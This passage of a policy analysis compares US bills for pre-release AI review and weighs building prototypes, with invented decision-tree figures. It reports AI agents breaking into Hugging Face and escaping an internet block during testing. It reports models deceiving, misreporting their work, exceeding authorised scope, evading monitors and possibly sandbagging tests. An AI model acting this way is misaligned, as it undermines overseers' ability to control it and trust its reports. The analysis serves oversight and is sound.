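### Proposals in Congress

| Proposal | Trigger | Who tests | Time limit | Criterion | Failure or silence |
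|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | First release, or deployment after a substantial change | National Security Agency (NSA) | 30 days, with one 30-day extension | The NSA's recommendations | Developer generally has to follow them, but may release if the government misses its deadline |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" | The developer; licensed outside verifiers for the largest | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one | Material risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Secretary can suspend the model; silence delays nothing |
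| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department sees a foreseeable, near-term risk | The developer and registered outside evaluators | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours | The same scale of harm, from three named sources | A federal judge can halt the model; silence delays nothing |
| Senate draft | Undecided | Under negotiation | Unpublished | Model judged "unsafe" | Government could block release; developer could go to court |

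The first two proposals are before House committees. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Trahan outlined a revised version on 19 November, but its text had not appeared a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The details of the act below come from the July text.

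The Senate draft is much less certain. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. They said the draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The senators were still negotiating how much power the government would have and who would run the tests.

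The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed will then lapse, and Democrats will control both chambers. The Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) that lawmakers had no clear consensus on the core ideas, or on whether federal law should override state laws. President Trump, who could veto a bill, has objected to anything that might slow the industry.

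### The NSA review

The American AI Security Act is the only one of the four that clearly requires a government review before each covered release. The developer would give the NSA the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules with the NSA and other agencies.

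This would make the test mandatory for developers. But the review depends on release, so it might not have covered the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Coverage would depend largely on whether the Commerce Department's rules treated internal use as deployment.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a model, much as the state laws do. Only the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need continuous assessment by a licensed outside verifier. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary.

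The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. This power would have covered the July model. The secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger was too imminent to wait.

A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Every order would have to include the conditions for ending it, and violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

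These procedures are much clearer than those Anthropic had in June. However, courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. If the provisional order lapsed first, a judge might never examine it. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have ended without judicial review.

The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might not prevent another order like the one in June, because officials could again cite the danger of a model reaching foreign military intelligence.

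Some critics think the emergency power is too narrow. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* argues that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. For example, a developer would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt, but the secretary could suspend the model only if it posed a catastrophic risk.

### Court orders and kill switches

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The danger used to justify the halt would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

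Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting a power that the government has already used against it, but it does support some power to block releases. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it called for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from arbitrary orders, but it could delay action when a model is already causing harm. The FRONTIER Act handles urgent cases better because an order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.

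Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. They introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. It would apparently not have applied to the attack, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

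### Whether a model could fail

A law can set a criterion that a model could fail, or only a procedure that the developer must complete. The American AI Security Act, as reported, sets only a procedure. The NSA would examine named types of danger, but neither developers nor the public would know beforehand how much help with a weapon was too much.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft are an improvement because they state how much harm counts, but neither sets a limit on probability. Suppose experts estimate that a model has a 0.1% chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people. The harm is far above 50 deaths, but the FRONTIER Act applies only if the risk is "foreseeable and material", and it doesn't settle whether 0.1% is material. A secretary could therefore suspend the model and a successor could allow it on the same evidence.

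The word "imminent" also does little to narrow the bill's scope. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so the disaster itself need not be imminent. Read literally, this could cover any model that already poses a material risk, even if nobody expects an attack for years. A court might well read it more narrowly.

Outside verifiers would use another criterion, which is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The model in the example, with 10 expected deaths a year, could pass if it were also expected to save 11 lives through better medicine. This criterion usefully counts what people lose when a good model isn't released. But a developer could make almost any risk acceptable by forecasting large enough benefits, and the people at risk may not be the people who benefit.

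The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would bar the release of systems it defines as superintelligent, using criteria that testers could check more directly. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the definition includes the ability to accelerate AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when someone tries to shut the system down. It is difficult to decide how capable a system must be to meet the definition. Astra can already break into well-protected systems, so if that ability alone were enough, the ban would cover a model that is already on sale.

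Congress could set the accepted probability and severity of harm and have an agency translate them into tests that it updates each year, instead of putting test scores in a statute. The FRONTIER Act already has a suitable mechanism, in which a new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them at least annually. But the bill leaves developers to identify their own risk thresholds, so those requirements might not include a common limit.

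### The case for compulsory approval

The main argument for compulsory approval is that developers can ignore voluntary arrangements. Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing, so a developer can refuse the government's test or release a model before the testers finish. The developers that refuse may be the ones whose models most need testing.

Approval would also treat competitors equally, which would reduce the commercial disadvantage of being careful. Equal rules would protect developers from unequal treatment by officials too. Just Security notes that some observers thought the government had singled out Anthropic in June, because the Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February. With a published criterion, outsiders could check whether officials had treated Anthropic like other developers.

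According to Carvao, CAISI has said that its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched. This is good evidence that government testing helps, but weaker evidence that the law should require it, since both companies had agreed to the tests.

### Delay and scarce expertise

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that oversight before release could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, would accept reviews that take a few days or weeks. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model. If a review had started with that warning, 30 days of review would have delayed the release by about three days, and 60 days by about a month.

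A month's delay seems reasonable for a model at OpenAI's highest danger level. But holding back a model can also reduce security. Axios reports that losing access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 weakened American allies' cyber capabilities. A law could reduce this problem by letting vetted defenders use a model during its review.

Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than the length of a single review. If five developers each submitted six models or major updates a year, the NSA would have an average of 2.5 reviews in progress at once if each took 30 days, or about 5 if each took 60. If the rules also covered smaller updates, so that each developer made two submissions a month in total, those averages would rise to about 10 and 20. CAISI had completed just over 40 evaluations in total by May 2026. The definition of a "substantial" change would therefore matter almost as much as the deadline.

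The office that would run the FRONTIER Act's system would also need experts, and *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises how little the bill provides for that office. Private verifiers could do much of the technical work, but the office would still need people who could tell a good verifier from a bad one.

Staff shortages make it important whether a release can go ahead when the agency misses its deadline. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could release a model because the NSA was too busy to finish its review. If a missed deadline blocked the release instead, an understaffed agency could hold up the whole industry, or officials could stop a model without giving reasons. A compromise would be to allow only a limited release to known users after a missed deadline, and to require a written decision before general release. This would keep most of the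 protection against misuse by people with few resources, while letting the developer begin releasing the model.

### Capture and foreign competition

A regulator can come to serve the companies it regulates. Agencies that regulate AI would be especially vulnerable to this because they would depend on developers for technical information and might recruit from the same small group of experts as the developers. The FRONTIER Act would make verifiers disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry, and it would require the government to report each year on whether they remain independent. These protections are sensible, but they don't cover the officials who license the verifiers.

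Politicians could also misuse the power. Carvao points out that China's review system mixes safety with industrial strategy and political control. He warns that American reviews could gradually become a licensing system unless Congress limits them to clearly defined dangers. Published criteria, deadlines and a right to appeal would make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike.

Opponents also argue that foreign developers would overtake American ones while American models waited for approval. Many countries have few controls of their own. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements in areas such as the control of deployment.

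This argument is weaker when the competitor is China, because Chinese developers already go through a review before offering many public services. Its strength also depends on how far ahead the American model is. If the model has a dangerous ability that no foreign model has, a review of 30 to 60 days delays attackers' access to that ability and probably reduces the developer's lead only slightly. The review achieves much less if equivalent models are already freely available.

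## Building and testing a model without a commitment to release it

Any review before release, voluntary or compulsory, starts after the developer has built the model. By then the developer has spent most of the money and has a possibly dangerous model on its servers. Whether it should have built the model depends a good deal on what it would do after a bad test result.

In the prototype phase, a developer builds and tests a model with no commitment to release it. Commitment comes in degrees. A company that has promised customers a model for October and included the sales in its forecasts can still cancel, but it would break its promise and lose the expected sales, while a research team that has promised nothing would lose only what it has already spent. Stopping is a realistic option if, before the tests begin, somebody at the company has the authority to stop, knows which results would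 call for it, and can do so without ruining the business.

Other industries have long experience of building things they may never sell. Drug companies and the military both do it under formal rules.

### Drug trials, where most candidates fail

In the United States, a company must send the Food and Drug Administration its laboratory and animal results before it gives a new drug to people. It then waits 30 days, during which the agency can block the trial. In phase 1, researchers usually give the drug to 20 to 80 people, mainly to check its safety. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients to look for signs that it works. In phase 3, they give it to several hundred or several thousand people to measure its benefits and harms well enough for the agency to decide on approval.

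The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade body, tracked drug candidates from 2011 to 2020 and found that 52% moved on from phase 1, 28.9% from phase 2 and 57.8% from phase 3. Regulators approved 90.6% of the resulting applications. At those rates, of 1,000 drugs that enter phase 1, about 150 reach phase 3 and 79 reach the market. Companies drop some of the other 921 for commercial reasons, so not all of them are unsafe or ineffective.

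A large drug company expects some drug candidates to fail, so it spreads its money across many. Each trial phase also exposes more people only after a smaller group has done well. In 2006, six volunteers in London became critically ill within hours of receiving an antibody called TGN1412, and the trial stopped before anyone else received it.

The comparison with drugs stops holding once a candidate has failed, because a failed AI model can still be copied over a network, and the company can still use it internally to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Volunteers in a drug trial have also agreed to take part after hearing the risks, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to take part when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test.

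When a chemist alters a molecule, the result is a new drug that generally has to go through the trial phases from the beginning. An AI developer, by contrast, can retrain a failed model and present it again within weeks, and for most frontier models the developer decides how much of the testing to repeat.

### Military prototypes and the decision to produce

The US military often pays for a prototype before it decides whether to buy the weapon. In 1986 the Air Force gave two teams of companies $691 million each to develop competing fighters, and both designs flew in 1990. In 1991 it chose Lockheed's YF-22, which became the F-22, and Northrop's YF-23 never went into production.

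Major US weapons programmes have traditionally had three formal decision points. At Milestone A, officials approve work on the technology, which may include prototypes. They approve detailed engineering at Milestone B and initial production at Milestone C. Federal law then keeps production at a low rate until the weapon has completed realistic operational tests. A Pentagon test office, separate from the programme's managers, reports the results to Congress.

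The military has not always kept testing ahead of production. When the Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 in March 2024, Lockheed Martin had already delivered nearly 1,000 of the aircraft. A bad test result at that point could have led to expensive repairs, but hardly to a decision not to build the F-35. An AI developer is in the same position if most of its staff already depend on a model by the time the testers report.

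A more basic difference is when the money is spent. A government that rejects a prototype fighter usually avoids most of the programme's cost, because building hundreds of aircraft is much more expensive than building two. An AI developer pays for training first, and each further copy of the model costs almost nothing. Rejecting the model therefore saves the developer little and gives up the income meant to pay for the training. The developer also judges its own prototype, whereas in defence the customer decides whether to start production.

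### A decision tree with invented numbers

Suppose a model costs 100 to build and earns 300 if the developer releases it. The model has a 20% chance of being unacceptable, in which case releasing it causes harm of 2,000. A test catches 80% of unacceptable models and wrongly fails 10% of acceptable ones.

| Model and test result | Probability | Contribution if the developer obeys the test | Contribution if it releases anyway |
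|---|---|---|---|
| Good, passes | 72% | 216 | 216 |
| Good, fails | 8% | 0 | 24 |
| Unacceptable, passes | 4% | −68 | −68 |
| Unacceptable, fails | 16% | 0 | −272 |
| Total | 100% | 148 | −100 |

Each contribution is the probability multiplied by the outcome, which is 300 for releasing a good model and 300 − 2,000 = −1,700 for releasing an unacceptable one. Releasing the model only if it passes the test is worth 148 once the model exists, or 48 after subtracting the building cost. Releasing it regardless of the test result loses 100 before the building cost and 200 after it. A developer that already knows it will release the model should therefore not build it.

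Most developers would obey some failing results and override others. If this one obeys a failing result with probability f, the whole project is worth 248f − 200, which is positive only if f is above about 81%. A company that overrides one failing result in four would therefore do better not to build the model.

The test also has to catch at least about 66% of unacceptable models. Below that, even always obeying its result doesn't cover the cost of building the model. Real tests can disagree widely. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's November 2026 models, thezvi notes that the company's own tests for High-level biological ability showed a slight decline, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He suspects that the model detected that it was being tested and underperformed, deliberately or not. That is a guess, but a developer with two such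 results can't be confident that its test catches 80% of unacceptable models.

The calculation so far assumes that building and testing do no harm. If they can cause the harm of 2,000, the plan is no longer worthwhile once the probability that they do exceeds 48 ÷ 2,000, or 2.4%. Nobody has good data for estimating that probability for a real frontier model. The attack on Hugging Face presumably did much less harm than this example assumes, which is nearly seven times what the model would earn. But OpenAI believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the attack. That would mean the models were more dangerous in testing than they would have been on sale, at least for this kind of attack.

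The calculation also includes harm to everyone, but a company may consider only the harm it bears itself. Two thirds of the models that fail the test are unacceptable, so releasing a failed model causes expected harm of 1,333 and earns the developer 300. If the developer bears only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, the release costs it 133 and leaves it 167 better off. On financial grounds alone, it would withhold a failed model only if it bore at least 22.5% of the harm.

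### The case for building first

The strongest reason to build a prototype is that some facts about a model are very hard to learn any other way. OpenAI discovered how persistent its long-running model was only when staff used it. Safety researchers also need flawed models to practise on, and developers sometimes make them deliberately. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development* compares this to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a germ more dangerous in order to study it.

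The freedom to stop has a value of its own. In the example, following the test result is worth 248 more than releasing the model regardless. A drug company can start work on a molecule that will probably fail because it, too, is free to stop. Without that freedom, an AI developer would have to be confident that a model was safe before training it, and forecasts of what a model will be able to do are not nearly good enough for that.

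A prototype also gives the developer time to repair faults before customers depend on the model, though the benefit depends on whether the repairs work. Suppose repairs turn half of the unacceptable models that failed the first test into good ones, and the developer retests every failed model, with errors independent of those in the first test. Retesting is then worth about 67 per failed model, before the cost of the repair. If the repairs fix nothing, retesting loses about 137 per failed model, because some unacceptable models pass the second test by luck. Retesting is worthwhile only if repairs fix at least about a third of the unacceptable models.

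### The case against building first

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, grants that tests before deployment are useful, but warns that a developer may discover only through testing that it has made something dangerous. Even if the company then decides against release, someone could steal the model or deploy it by accident. CFG therefore wants governments to define which systems are too risky to develop and to require safety guarantees before development starts.

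Its example is LLaMA, a Meta model that spread without the company's permission in 2023. Meta had already given the weights to approved researchers before they leaked, so the case is better evidence about the danger of sharing weights with a limited group than about theft from inside a company.

The general point about theft still holds, and there may be little time to react. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI got past the block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The agent did not copy any weights, but a connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry 2 terabytes, a plausible size for a large model, in about 27 minutes.

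Internal use is the objection with no real parallel in medicine. A company that withholds a model from customers may still have its engineers use it, and the model can then affect later models. In a passage of the GPT-6.2 system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says a model might alter test code or results, create unsuitable training data, or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. Such work could look ordinary and do no immediate damage. A model that failed its own tests could therefore weaken the tests of its successor.

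The 100 that the developer spent on building the model is a sunk cost. It is gone whether or not the developer releases the model, so it should not affect that decision. Managers often find this hard to accept, particularly if they promised investors a return. But organisations do sometimes abandon projects after spending heavily on them. The US Army cancelled its Comanche helicopter in 2004 after spending about $6.9 billion and flying two prototypes.

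Competition is a more serious problem. A patent generally stops rivals from selling the same drug while its owner finishes the trials, but a model has no comparable protection. Barkett and colleagues give the example of Boeing. When Airbus announced a more efficient version of its A320, Boeing modified the existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, because that was faster and cheaper. They argue that the resulting engineering compromises became steadily harder to reverse. CFG's example is a prototype Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian during a test drive in 2018. Engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried that it would make the car look overcautious next to competitors' vehicles.

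In the example, if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a developer would be justified in releasing a model that failed testing only if at least 77.5% of the expected harm would happen anyway. A developer can rarely know this share and has a strong incentive to overestimate it.

Finally, a tested model can be harder to withhold than an untested one, because testing produces impressive results and employees and partners find uses for the model. Developers can then point to specific benefits of release but can still only estimate the harm. Two cases from 2026 show how developers behaved in this position.

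### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, the day before its developer conference, it announced that it had shelved the release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, gives the reasons reported by the Wall Street Journal. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without checking back.

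According to Mint, OpenAI had made progress on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in which a more persistent model is more useful but may also keep going when it ought to stop and ask. A developer can probably learn this sort of thing only by building the model, so the case supports the argument from information.

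OpenAI gave up a planned launch of GPT-6.1 over faults that were less than catastrophic, which is good evidence that internal tests can hold back a release. But GPT-6.1 was only partly a prototype, since it already had a launch month and two products were due to use it.

Stopping also cost OpenAI fairly little, because GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for less than four weeks and was still a flagship it could sell. Suppose an older model already earns 250 of the 300 in the decision tree. Releasing the new one then gains only 50, and the developer has a financial reason to withhold it after a failed test even if the developer bears only 4% of the harm. We should expect companies to shelve minor updates much more readily than a model that is their only answer to a competitor.

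It is less clear whether OpenAI had decided beforehand what would count as failing. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users. In the remarks that Rai and Mint quote, she gave no figure for that bar, which may have been a written limit or a judgement that managers reached after seeing the results.

OpenAI also kept the base model for further training, so it had shelved only one version of Astra. This made good commercial sense, since the objections concerned behaviour that further training might improve. But cancelling the October launch did not reduce the dangers of theft and internal use, which come from having the model at all.

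OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. Anthropic's stock-market debut was days away, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The timing doesn't prove that commercial pressure was the deciding factor, because OpenAI had been under similar pressure in September, when it held GPT-6.1 back.

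OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports, in a safety overview quoted by thezvi, that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

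One explanation is that GPT-6.1 was much worse than this and OpenAI fixed most of the problem. Another is that the company accepted in November what it had rejected in September. The comparisons thezvi quotes are all with GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show which explanation is right. OpenAI could clarify this by publishing the scores of GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests, along with the standard that applied to each.

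GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model that OpenAI released at its High level for AI self-improvement. The company expanded its monitoring, strengthened containment for internal training and tests, and gave only a small approved group access to the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. However, the model was in some respects harder to supervise than the one it replaced.

### Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview

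Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not make it generally available. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reported that the company gave access only to partners in a new programme, Project Glasswing. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, but Anthropic thought it was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. It had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

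*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page report on the model, the first such report it had published without selling the model described. WaveSpeed, an AI vendor, quotes Anthropic as saying, "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available". In the same statement, Anthropic said its eventual goal was to let users safely deploy models of this class at scale.

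Withholding Mythos Preview from the public was a real option, and Anthropic took it at some cost in revenue. But Anthropic apparently did not plan to withhold all models of this class. It was deciding when to sell models this capable and with which safeguards.

Later events fit that reading. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted organisations. Anthropic writes in *Claude Mythos 5.2* that it developed the Fable models to offer Mythos-level abilities more widely, with safeguards that block or limit the models' performance in risky areas. By version 5.2, Fable and Mythos were the same underlying model. Fable scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to the safeguards.

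Access to the restricted models also grew. Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and later opened verification programmes that security teams and life scientists could apply to. Mythos 5.2 is now a product for selected customers rather than a prototype, with a published price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

The restriction still gave the partners time to repair flaws before similar abilities became common, and it gave Anthropic two months to work on safeguards for the public version. Restricted access can also make it easier to act on a bad test result, because a developer with an option between shelving the model and releasing it to everyone has less reason to argue with its testers. Suppose that offering a model that failed its tests to vetted users earns 90, and that the model causes harm of only 100 in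 their hands if it is in fact unacceptable. The expected value of restricted access is then about 23, compared with zero for shelving the model and a loss of 1,033 for releasing it to everyone.

The weakness of such a restriction is that "time to prepare" has no clear end unless someone sets a measure for it. One measure would have been the share of reported vulnerabilities that software makers had fixed. With a target of, say, 90% for the most serious flaws, outsiders could have judged whether June was too early.

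### Conditions for a defensible prototype phase

The case for building first is strongest when the danger comes mainly from wide access, because the developer can find out how serious the danger is while only a few testers have the model. It is weakest when the model could cause its worst harm before release, either by escaping the developer's control or by being stolen by a well-resourced thief. Testing before release doesn't remove those dangers, so CFG's proposal to set rules before development is much more persuasive in these cases.

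Before training, the developer should therefore estimate the chance of serious harm during building and testing, and compare the pessimistic end of the estimate with what it stands to gain. In the invented example, the maximum was 2.4%. If nobody can defend any estimate, the developer should first train a smaller model or improve its containment. OpenAI has already taken steps to improve containment for Astra and similar models, with stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints.

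The developer should also write down which results would count as failing before it sees any scores, and name a person who can stop the project without the agreement of whoever runs the launch. It should avoid announcing dates or signing customers until the model has passed. This will sometimes delay income, but a company that can't afford the delay probably couldn't afford to withhold a model that failed.

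A model that fails its release tests should not be available to staff by default. OpenAI now has an alignment test that can block internal use of its most capable models, and a model that fails its release tests should have to take that test again. The developer should also set a date for deleting the weights unless someone makes a case for keeping them. If a failed model in the example has a 1% chance each year of being stolen and causing the full harm, the expected harm from keeping it is about 13 a year, so its research value should be at least that high.

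A model that has been trained further should count as a new candidate, so testers should repeat the affected tests and report the results beside those of the version that failed.

AI developers could fairly easily copy another rule from drug regulation. American law requires companies to register most trials after phase 1 in a public database within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, so outsiders can see that a trial took place even if the company later abandons the drug. Frontier developers have no equivalent register, so a model that fails without an announcement may leave no public record. A full public entry could reveal a developer's plans to its competitors. The developer could instead file the entry with a government body when training starts, and the body could publish it a year later, noting whether the developer had released, changed or abandoned the model.

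## Whether testing makes release the default

There is no register of frontier models that failed their tests, so outsiders mostly see the models that passed. Some critics suspect that these passes are weak evidence of safety. They think developers have repeated the same steps so often that testing has become a routine part of launching. The theory behind this suspicion comes from the study of the *Challenger* accident.

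### The Challenger launch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). It means that people in an organisation come to accept departures from a safety norm because no disaster has followed.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and their designers assumed that hot gas would not damage them. Engineers found the first damage after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, and recorded it openly. But the shuttle kept returning safely, and Barkett and colleagues describe how each flight came to count as evidence that the damage was tolerable. By January 1986, when engineers at Morton Thiokol asked NASA to wait for warmer weather, both organisations had accepted damaged seals for more than four years.

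In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed that it was safe. She rejected the common explanation that managers in such disasters know the danger and gamble. Normalisation can therefore occur even when staff are honest and the checklist is complete. It is also hard to detect from outside, because a careful organisation and one whose standards are slipping can produce the same reports and signatures.

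The comparison with AI has limits, most of which Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. Their other two cases are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the Boeing 737 MAX. All three ended in disaster, so they show how normalisation works but not how often it leads to disaster. Engineers could remove an O-ring and measure the damage, but testers often can't tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or ordinary variation. AI companies are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage, but that may not help if the pressures on them stay the same.

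### Four pressures on a release gate

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms that cause organisations to drift. One is production pressure, which comes from competition between companies and rivalry between the United States and China. It can weaken a release gate even if nobody skips a test. A team that has announced a launch date may choose a two-day test over a two-week one, read a borderline score as a pass, or ask for proof of danger before agreeing to a delay.

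Boeing's case shows how such decisions accumulate. MCAS, the software that pushed down the noses of the two planes that crashed, was initially a minor system for rare situations. Engineers later gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor. An assessment found each change acceptable. Reviewers who assess changes one at a time can approve a series that nobody would have approved as a whole.

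Past success creates false assurance, which leads companies to justify the next release by pointing to the last one. If a company released a model with a certain refusal rate and nothing went wrong, a reviewer who wants a higher rate has to explain why the old rate is no longer good enough. That becomes harder to argue after each release without an incident, even as the models become more dangerous.

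Vaughan calls the loss of information inside an organisation "structural secrecy". The division of labour is enough to keep facts from the people who need them, even if nobody hides anything. The operators at Three Mile Island had handled small faults with informal workarounds and didn't report them systematically, so the people who could have changed the procedures never saw the pattern. At an AI company, the people deciding on a launch may read one team's summary of another team's results. OpenAI had a similar problem. About six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet, but the tests continued.

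The fourth mechanism is the weakening of outside oversight. The Federal Aviation Administration came to trust Boeing over decades of mostly successful work, and Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the agency's behalf. Barkett and colleagues see the same danger in AI, because people learn to assess frontier models mainly by building them, so the expertise is concentrated among developers. Outside testing before a release could become a formality, reported in a standard paragraph of the system card.

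This mechanism fits AI less well than the others do, because AI had no strong oversight to weaken. Outside testing has grown since GPT-4, from one small evaluation team and some invited experts to two government institutes and several groups working inside the companies. Outside testers still depend on developers for access, as they always have.

### What thirty uneventful releases prove

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The 24 shuttle flights before the accident had all succeeded, but the chance of that was 79% even if the engineers were right, compared with almost 100% if the managers were right. The clean record was therefore only slight evidence for the managers' estimate over the engineers'.

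The same problem arises with AI. Suppose developers have made 30 independent, equally risky releases without a disaster. By the rule for clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the chance of disaster is about 9.5% per release. If the chance were that high, ten more releases would have a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster. Developers would need about 3,000 clean releases to show that the chance was below 1 in 1,000, which would take a century at 30 a year.

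The record is still some evidence against high risk. If each release had carried a 20% chance of disaster, developers would have had only about a 1 in 800 chance of getting through 30 releases without one, so anyone who predicted that level of danger was very probably wrong.

But the two assumptions make the record look better than it is. Releases are not alike, because the models keep getting more capable. If each release were 10% riskier than the one before, 30 clean releases would be consistent with a risk of up to about 29% on the next one. Releases are not independent either, since a company may rely on the same monitoring system for every model, and a flaw in it would affect them all. Some harms also take time to appear. A thief might wait a year before using stolen weights, so it is too early to count the most recent releases as clean.

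Near misses provide much more information than a count of disasters. NASA had years of evidence of damage to its seals, but it judged them by the safe landings and treated the damage as minor. The Hugging Face attack was a warning for AI developers. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating earlier releases as precedent rather than proof, and requiring separate evidence of safety for each more capable generation.

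### Revisions to the safety frameworks

Outsiders can't attend launch meetings, so the companies' published frameworks are the best record of whether, and when, their standards loosen. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares the wording of successive public versions of 12 developers' frameworks. The table lists the versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with notable events close to each date.

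| Date | Version | Main change | Events close to the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | Promises to pause scaling or delay release if safety procedures fall behind | GPT-4 launched in March |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI Beta | Promises continued access for outside researchers and governments | UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1.0 | First version | GPT-4o launched four days earlier; Seoul summit began four days later |
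| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Allows interim safeguards where version 1.0 called for a pause | OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Adds recommended security levels and an approach to deceptive models | DeepSeek released R1 in January |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Adds a weapons threshold and splits the one for AI research | Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro six days earlier |
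| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Allows weaker requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Gemini 2.5 Pro in March; OpenAI released o3 the next day |
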